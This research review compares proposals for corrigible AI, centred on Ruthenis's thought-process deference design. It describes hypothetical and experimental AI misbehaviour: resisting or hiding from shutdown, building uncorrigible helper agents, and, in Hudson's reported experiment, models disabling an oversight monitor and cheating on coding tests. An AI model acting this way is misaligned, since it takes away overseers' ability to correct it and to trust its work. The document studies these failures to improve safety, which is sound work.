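*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, has mixed results. It describes models that can judge how confident they are in their own knowledge and use that judgment to make decisions, which resembles the AI's task of rating its own reasoning. The models had only limited success at anticipating their answers before giving them, and the researchers suspected that all but one were using some other strategy.

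If an AI's summaries were poor, engineers could try training it to produce better ones. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* surveys such work, including models trained to explain their own internal computations or confess hidden objectives, and finds early promise. But training can also make self-reports worse. Developers already monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This reasoning is surprisingly faithful on the most complex tasks, but it could become less so if training starts to reward it for how it looks. Human approval in Ruthenis's design might have a similar effect, since it teaches the AI which summaries people like.

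Ruthenis would probably give little weight to any of these results. His December 2023 post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, defends the older theoretical arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) against evidence from language models. Ruthenis accepted that language models don't behave as those arguments predict, but took this as a sign that the models were not on course to become AGI. One commenter found the conclusion overstated and thought that careful experiments on current models could provide significant data. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than those of 2026. If Ruthenis was right, engineers would have no good way to test the corrigibility proposal before trying it on the AI it was meant for.

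### Ruthenis's later work on interpretability

In the two months after the proposal, Ruthenis turned to the tools it would need. In a December 2022 post on internal interfaces, Ruthenis argues that researchers should decode the formats in which parts of an AI exchange information. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, from January 2023, narrows the target to the world-model and lists a manually designed corrigible setup among the possible benefits of being able to read and edit it. Ruthenis also gives a new reason why an AI's plans and thoughts might be hard to decode: their format might differ between humans and AIs, and even from one AI to another. That possibility weakens the case for translating the first summaries by hand and makes the hard-coded request for an honest translation look relatively better.

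The January post also reports a result relevant to the plan to write the low validity prior into the world-model. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When prompted about the tower, the model behaved as if the tower were in Rome, but when prompted about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Ruthenis suspected that a unified world-model either already exists and researchers haven't managed to see it properly, or will appear only in more capable AIs. Without one, an AI might agree when asked that all its reasoning is bad, and still turn the heating down without questioning that decision.

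## How it differs from other accounts of corrigibility

Ruthenis's AI defers to people about its own reasoning because it starts out believing that the reasoning is bad. Ruthenis intends it to stop deferring as people approve more of what it does. Other researchers disagree about what an AI should defer about, what should make it defer and whether it should ever stop.

### A list of required behaviours

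Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent by its behaviour. It lets its programmers change it or shut it down, doesn't manipulate them, keeps safety measures working and makes sure any agents it builds behave the same way. Ruthenis instead describes a way of thinking and expects this behaviour to follow from it.

The design deals with manipulation most directly, since the AI doubts its own ideas about how to talk to people. It covers shutdown only indirectly. If the office AI thought of hiding from an operator who was about to switch it off, that plan would be unfamiliar, so people would review it before the AI could act on it. Nothing makes the AI repair the feedback file if it breaks. The AI couldn't get approval for new kinds of plan, which might prompt it to report the fault, but it could continue with the heating plans it already trusts.

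The design leaves out successors and subagents, as one commenter on *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* noted. Suppose the office AI wants to build a small AI for each floor to run the thermostats. It asks for approval to build the first one because the plan is new. But the helper has no hand-written code around it and no doubt about its own reasoning, and after enough approvals the office AI would build more helpers without asking. Soares and colleagues would require every helper to be corrigible too, including the first.

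They would probably object to the structure as well. They write that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, designers shouldn't respond by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. Ruthenis keeps the trained search and adds a component to catch its bad plans, which looks rather similar. Ruthenis could reply that feedback changes the problems the AI gives to the search, so fewer bad plans should appear over time. But that doesn't help much early on, when people most need protection from a trick.

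Soares and colleagues had no design that met their conditions. Even for an agent with a shutdown button, they knew of no way to meet five narrower requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) treats the property as a broad disposition to help people stay informed, fix their mistakes and remain in control. He has in mind an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, perhaps by predicting how the overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did this?" When the overseer presses the off button, the AI turns off because the overseer prefers that, so it doesn't need to doubt its reasoning. Christiano also expects deference to become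 more reliable as AI improves, because a smarter AI is better at predicting that people don't want it to lie to them.

Christiano argues that such an AI needn't be perfect at the start. Even if it knows the overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer wants that approximation improved, so it will help to correct itself and build successors that are closer to the target. He calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

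Ruthenis relies on a similar hope that an AI aligned at roughly the human level "should help us along with aligning itself" as it becomes smarter.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares this kind of plan to building a new type of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can fix every leak that appears on the lake, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they need a theory of storms, salt and rust. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. It may then examine a habit that had kept its behaviour looking good and decide to drop it. Developers can train against the misbehaviour they see, but this may only teach the AI to pass their tests. Gillen thinks the approach is almost certain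 to fail, but accepts that a method based on thinking up possible flaws could overestimate the risk.

One commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice such a change in itself and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed this could happen but thought most changes would be too quick for that, since people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it at once. Another commenter answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and tend to lose their religion in stages.

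Ruthenis's AI has an advantage here because it asks about unfamiliar thoughts, which might give the early warning that the first commenter wanted. But while conditions are still easy, people have to approve its way of recognising unfamiliar thoughts, without being able to see whether it would work in harder conditions.

Gillen contrasts Christiano's basin with the older idea of an agent that understands that it may be flawed. The older idea works only if the agent keeps doubting some parts of its reasoning as it learns and becomes confident about many other things. Gillen says this is easy to arrange in a toy model but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic one. Ruthenis doesn't attempt it, since approval steadily removes the AI's doubt. The design starts with the older idea and later depends on something like the basin.

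In an online exchange about agents that update on evidence, one commenter argued that such an agent always remains correctable, even if its doubt fades. If it is certain that its operators won't want to shut it down, and they then try to do so in obvious fear, it should suspect that it has missed something and look for new explanations. The other commenter replied that the agent is corrigible only for a while, because the mechanism stops working after enough updates. The reply seems right, since the first commenter accepted that the agent would eventually stop listening to people it judged unreasonable, and an agent with bad judgment might stop listening to reasonable people too.

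### Turner's outside view

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, starts from the same Arbital passage as Ruthenis and also arrives at the idea of an AI that doubts its own reasoning. He had the idea in 2018, four years before Ruthenis's post.

Turner compares the AI to someone who runs a country and thinks they could help many more people if they set all the rules. As far as they can tell, they really do want to help. But this reasoning has usually led to terrible things, so they don't act on it, even though it still feels right. This is called taking the outside view, or judging a conclusion by how well similar reasoning has worked before. A more ordinary example is someone who feels sure they can finish a project in a week but allows more time because their earlier estimates were too short.

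An AI could do this systematically because it can run its own algorithm. Turner imagines an assistant that is extremely sure that its boss wants it to wipe the boss's computer. Before acting, it invents many possible bosses, each with values and a way of acting on them, so it knows exactly what each one wants. It runs a copy of itself with each boss, and the copy tries to work out what that boss wants. The assistant then takes the cases where the copy became sure that the boss wanted the computer wiped, and counts how often the copy was right.

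Suppose the assistant simulates 10,000 bosses, and in 200 cases its simulated copy becomes sure that the boss wants the computer wiped. If only 6 of those 200 bosses wanted that, the assistant should put its chance of being right at 3%, however sure it feels, and ask first. If 196 of them did, its chance is 98% and it can probably go ahead. Turner calls this calibrated deference, meaning that the AI overrides people only when it knows better than they do what they want.

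The main difference from Ruthenis's design is that Turner's assistant finds its flaws by simulation, while Ruthenis's AI may learn about its flaws only from people and has to ignore good evidence from anywhere else. Turner's approach takes up no one's time and could reveal mistakes that no human has thought of. It also gives the AI grounds for its doubt, whereas Ruthenis's engineers just set the starting estimate low.

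However, the simulated bosses come from the AI's own ideas about people. Suppose every simulated boss who says "I need a fresh start" wants a clean computer, because the AI hasn't considered that someone might mean a holiday. The AI's copy is then right in every simulation, so the AI wipes the real boss's computer even if the boss wanted a week off. Turner says calibrated deference would avoid the problem of fully updated deference, but that seems true only if the simulated bosses include someone enough like the real one. Ruthenis's feedback channel uses real people, who know what they meant, although they can also make mistakes.

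Both designs face a regress. A complete copy of Turner's assistant would also stop to simulate itself, and its copy would do the same. Turner avoids this by leaving the self-check out of the copy or limiting it to a fixed depth, so the assistant never fully tests the self-check. Ruthenis's AI does doubt its way of checking itself, so people have to intervene by hand at the start.

Both also need a measure of similarity. Turner gives this as one reason his idea would be hard to program directly, along with the difficulty of inferring values from people who aren't fully rational. He offers the outside view as a description of corrigible reasoning and is pessimistic about simple ways to implement it.

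One commenter on Turner's post thought humans' pessimism about their own abilities is fairly self-contradictory. Someone who thinks "my reasoning might not be right" must have some standard of rightness. An AI could work out what that standard requires, average over its remaining uncertainty, and choose the action that scored best. The commenter suggested that people stay pessimistic because they judge themselves by inconsistent rules of thumb and can't think fast enough for the inconsistencies to cause much trouble. It isn't obvious that anyone should copy this into an AI.

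Turner replied that an ideal reasoner could follow the policy that is best on average, but that overcoming bias still involves checking how well one's algorithm does in a given situation. This is a good defence of his own proposal, because his assistant's doubt is an ordinary estimate of its error rate, which it can use in a calculation without contradiction.

The objection is more serious for Ruthenis. Arbital asks for a kind of doubt that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over", but the validity prior is a probability like any other. Suppose the office AI gets an offer from an electricity supplier that expires before anyone can answer a question. Accepting would save €1,000 if the AI's reasoning is sound and cost €50 if it isn't. With 10% confidence, the average gain is

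$$0.1 \times 1000 - 0.9 \times 50 = 55,$$

so an AI that averages would accept. In Ruthenis's design, the hand-written code stops it, because the code refers every plan with low enough confidence to people. The AI's doubt only supplies the number, and the code has to enforce the deference.

### Three approaches that don't read thoughts

Ruthenis's design requires people to read at least a few of the AI's thoughts, or engineers to specify an honest translation of them. Three later approaches are meant to get corrigibility from the AI's goals instead.

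Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, an approach he calls Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST). If someone asks such an AI for coffee, it checks that the cup won't burn them and that nobody will mind, then fetches the coffee in a way that is easy to follow and interrupt. Developers would train it on examples of corrigible behaviour, gradually expose it to new situations and correct any lapses. They could use interpretability tools, but the plan doesn't depend on them. Harms wants a single goal because any other goal would give the AI a reason to set corrigibility aside. The drawback is that the AI could be misused. It would build a bioweapon if the people in charge of it confirmed that they wanted one.

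Harms argued that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, and that an AI that narrowly missed it would still let people correct it. In 2025, after talking to Gillen, he became more pessimistic. He now thinks that the basin metaphor hides a critical difficulty, because making an AI slightly more corrigible might require building an almost entirely new one. He also found a serious error in his mathematical definition, which scored an AI by how much power it gave a person. Let $f(a, b)$ be the outcome the AI brings about when the person's real values are $a$ and their actions express values $b$. With $v$ and $v'$ drawn at random from the same range of possible values, a simplified version of the score is

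$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\big].$$

The first term in Harms's formula rewards the AI for serving the values that someone's actions express. The second term is a baseline that covers exactly the cases where people act on their real values. Because it is subtracted, the AI is rewarded for making those cases bad. The AI scores best by obeying people whose actions don't match their values and ruining the world for everyone else. Since people normally act on their real values, it would ruin the world. Harms abandoned the formula. He still considers CAST the least bad way to build AGI, but thinks it would be wiser to hold off on building it.

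Gillen points out that CAST loses the original requirement that the AI understand it may be flawed. Harms thinks this requirement focuses too much on the AI's beliefs and architecture and too little on its ultimate goals. The same criticism applies to Ruthenis's proposal, which adds a belief and some code but does not change the AI's goals.

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson gives the AI a way to refuse updates without penalty. The new goal scores each action by how well it would serve the old goal if the AI refused updates, whether or not the AI actually refuses, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. The AI considers only the score of its present choice, so it has no future reward to protect.

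In Hudson's example, the AI has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can detour to a button that disables these requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the AI refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, because it may be shut down on the way, and the detour is worth 8. An ordinary AI goes straight and refuses, and if its developers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Under the new goal, going straight is worth 10 with refusal and $10 + \delta$ with acceptance, while the detour is worth at most $8 + \delta$, so the AI goes straight and accepts shutdown.

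Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects regardless of the goal behind it. Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the new one. With the new goal, they still cheated in about 92% of cases.

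An AI with Hudson's goal accepts correction but can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it, whereas Ruthenis's AI asks about unfamiliar plans before it acts. Hudson's method also doesn't discourage the AI from blocking updates when it can do so without losing anything. A version of the method that covers successors penalises the AI for creating incorrigible agents, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them.

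In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Nayebi proves that no single ordinary reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements across a broad class of problems. Nayebi therefore uses five ranked rewards: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for lying or acting without approval. In a one-round off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait for the human, however much the AI has learned, because waiting has the most heavily weighted reward. Any agents the AI builds inherit the same five rewards.

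Nayebi extends the proof to many rounds and to AIs that have learned the rewards imperfectly, but the conditions are very restrictive. Let $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ be the weights, $B$ the limit on the task reward, and $\gamma$ the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The theorem's conditions imply that

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5) < \alpha_4.$$

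The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only AIs that give very little weight to the next round. Its upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so even a small error in the learned rewards makes the bound useless for long tasks.

Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. Using it would also require measuring whether everything the AI says is true, which could be about as hard as reading its thoughts. No general method can determine whether a hacked AI will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

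Of these accounts, only Turner's and Ruthenis's have the AI defer less as it proves reliable.

| Account | What the AI defers about | What makes it defer | Should deference fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Shutdown and changes to itself | Left open, but ideally it has no incentive to resist | No |
| Christiano | Anything the overseer has preferences about | It acts on the overseer's current preferences | Not while the overseer wants it |
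| Turner | Conclusions that its algorithm often gets wrong | Its record of errors in simulation | Yes, where it really knows better |
| Ruthenis | Its own reasoning | A low validity prior that only human feedback can raise | Yes, for one kind of reasoning at a time |
| Harms | Everything | Corrigibility is its only goal | No |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Updates through designated channels | A bonus for accepting them | No |
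| Nayebi | Each action it proposes | Waiting for approval has the highest-ranked reward | No |

### Is "I am incomplete" a simple idea?

Much of this machinery might be unnecessary if training could teach an AI to think of itself as incomplete. Christiano shares Yudkowsky's intuition that corrigibility may have a simple core, and expects corrigible behaviour to be easy to learn. In 2017, he put the chance at about 50% that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is important for analysing AI systems. Yudkowsky worried that a principle like this could lead to extreme behaviour once a more intelligent AI reconsidered it. Christiano disagreed because he expects the principle to shape how the AI reasons without the AI ever considering it explicitly.

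In an online discussion, one participant thought that "you are incomplete, you will never be complete" captures a lot of what people mean by corrigibility. Another agreed that the idea may be philosophically simple, but doubted that there is a simple or natural way to get the necessary philosophy into an AI. This participant found the distinction between the map and the territory, or between beliefs and the world, simple and close to the core of human sanity, but it isn't clear how to build an AI that recognizes it.

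Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural" in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, and they think that training an AI to be capable works against it. If they are right, an AI might easily understand corrigibility and still not stay corrigible, since everything else it learned would make it less so. Hudson's experiment is weak evidence that current models can follow a short description of a corrigible goal, but following an instruction in a prompt is much easier than keeping a disposition through years of learning and self-improvement.

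Ruthenis would have engineers add the humility directly, but only as a low estimate of the AI's own reliability. The agent in the Arbital passage also thinks it is good that people want to correct it. An AI could believe that its reasoning is bad without caring whether anyone fixes it.
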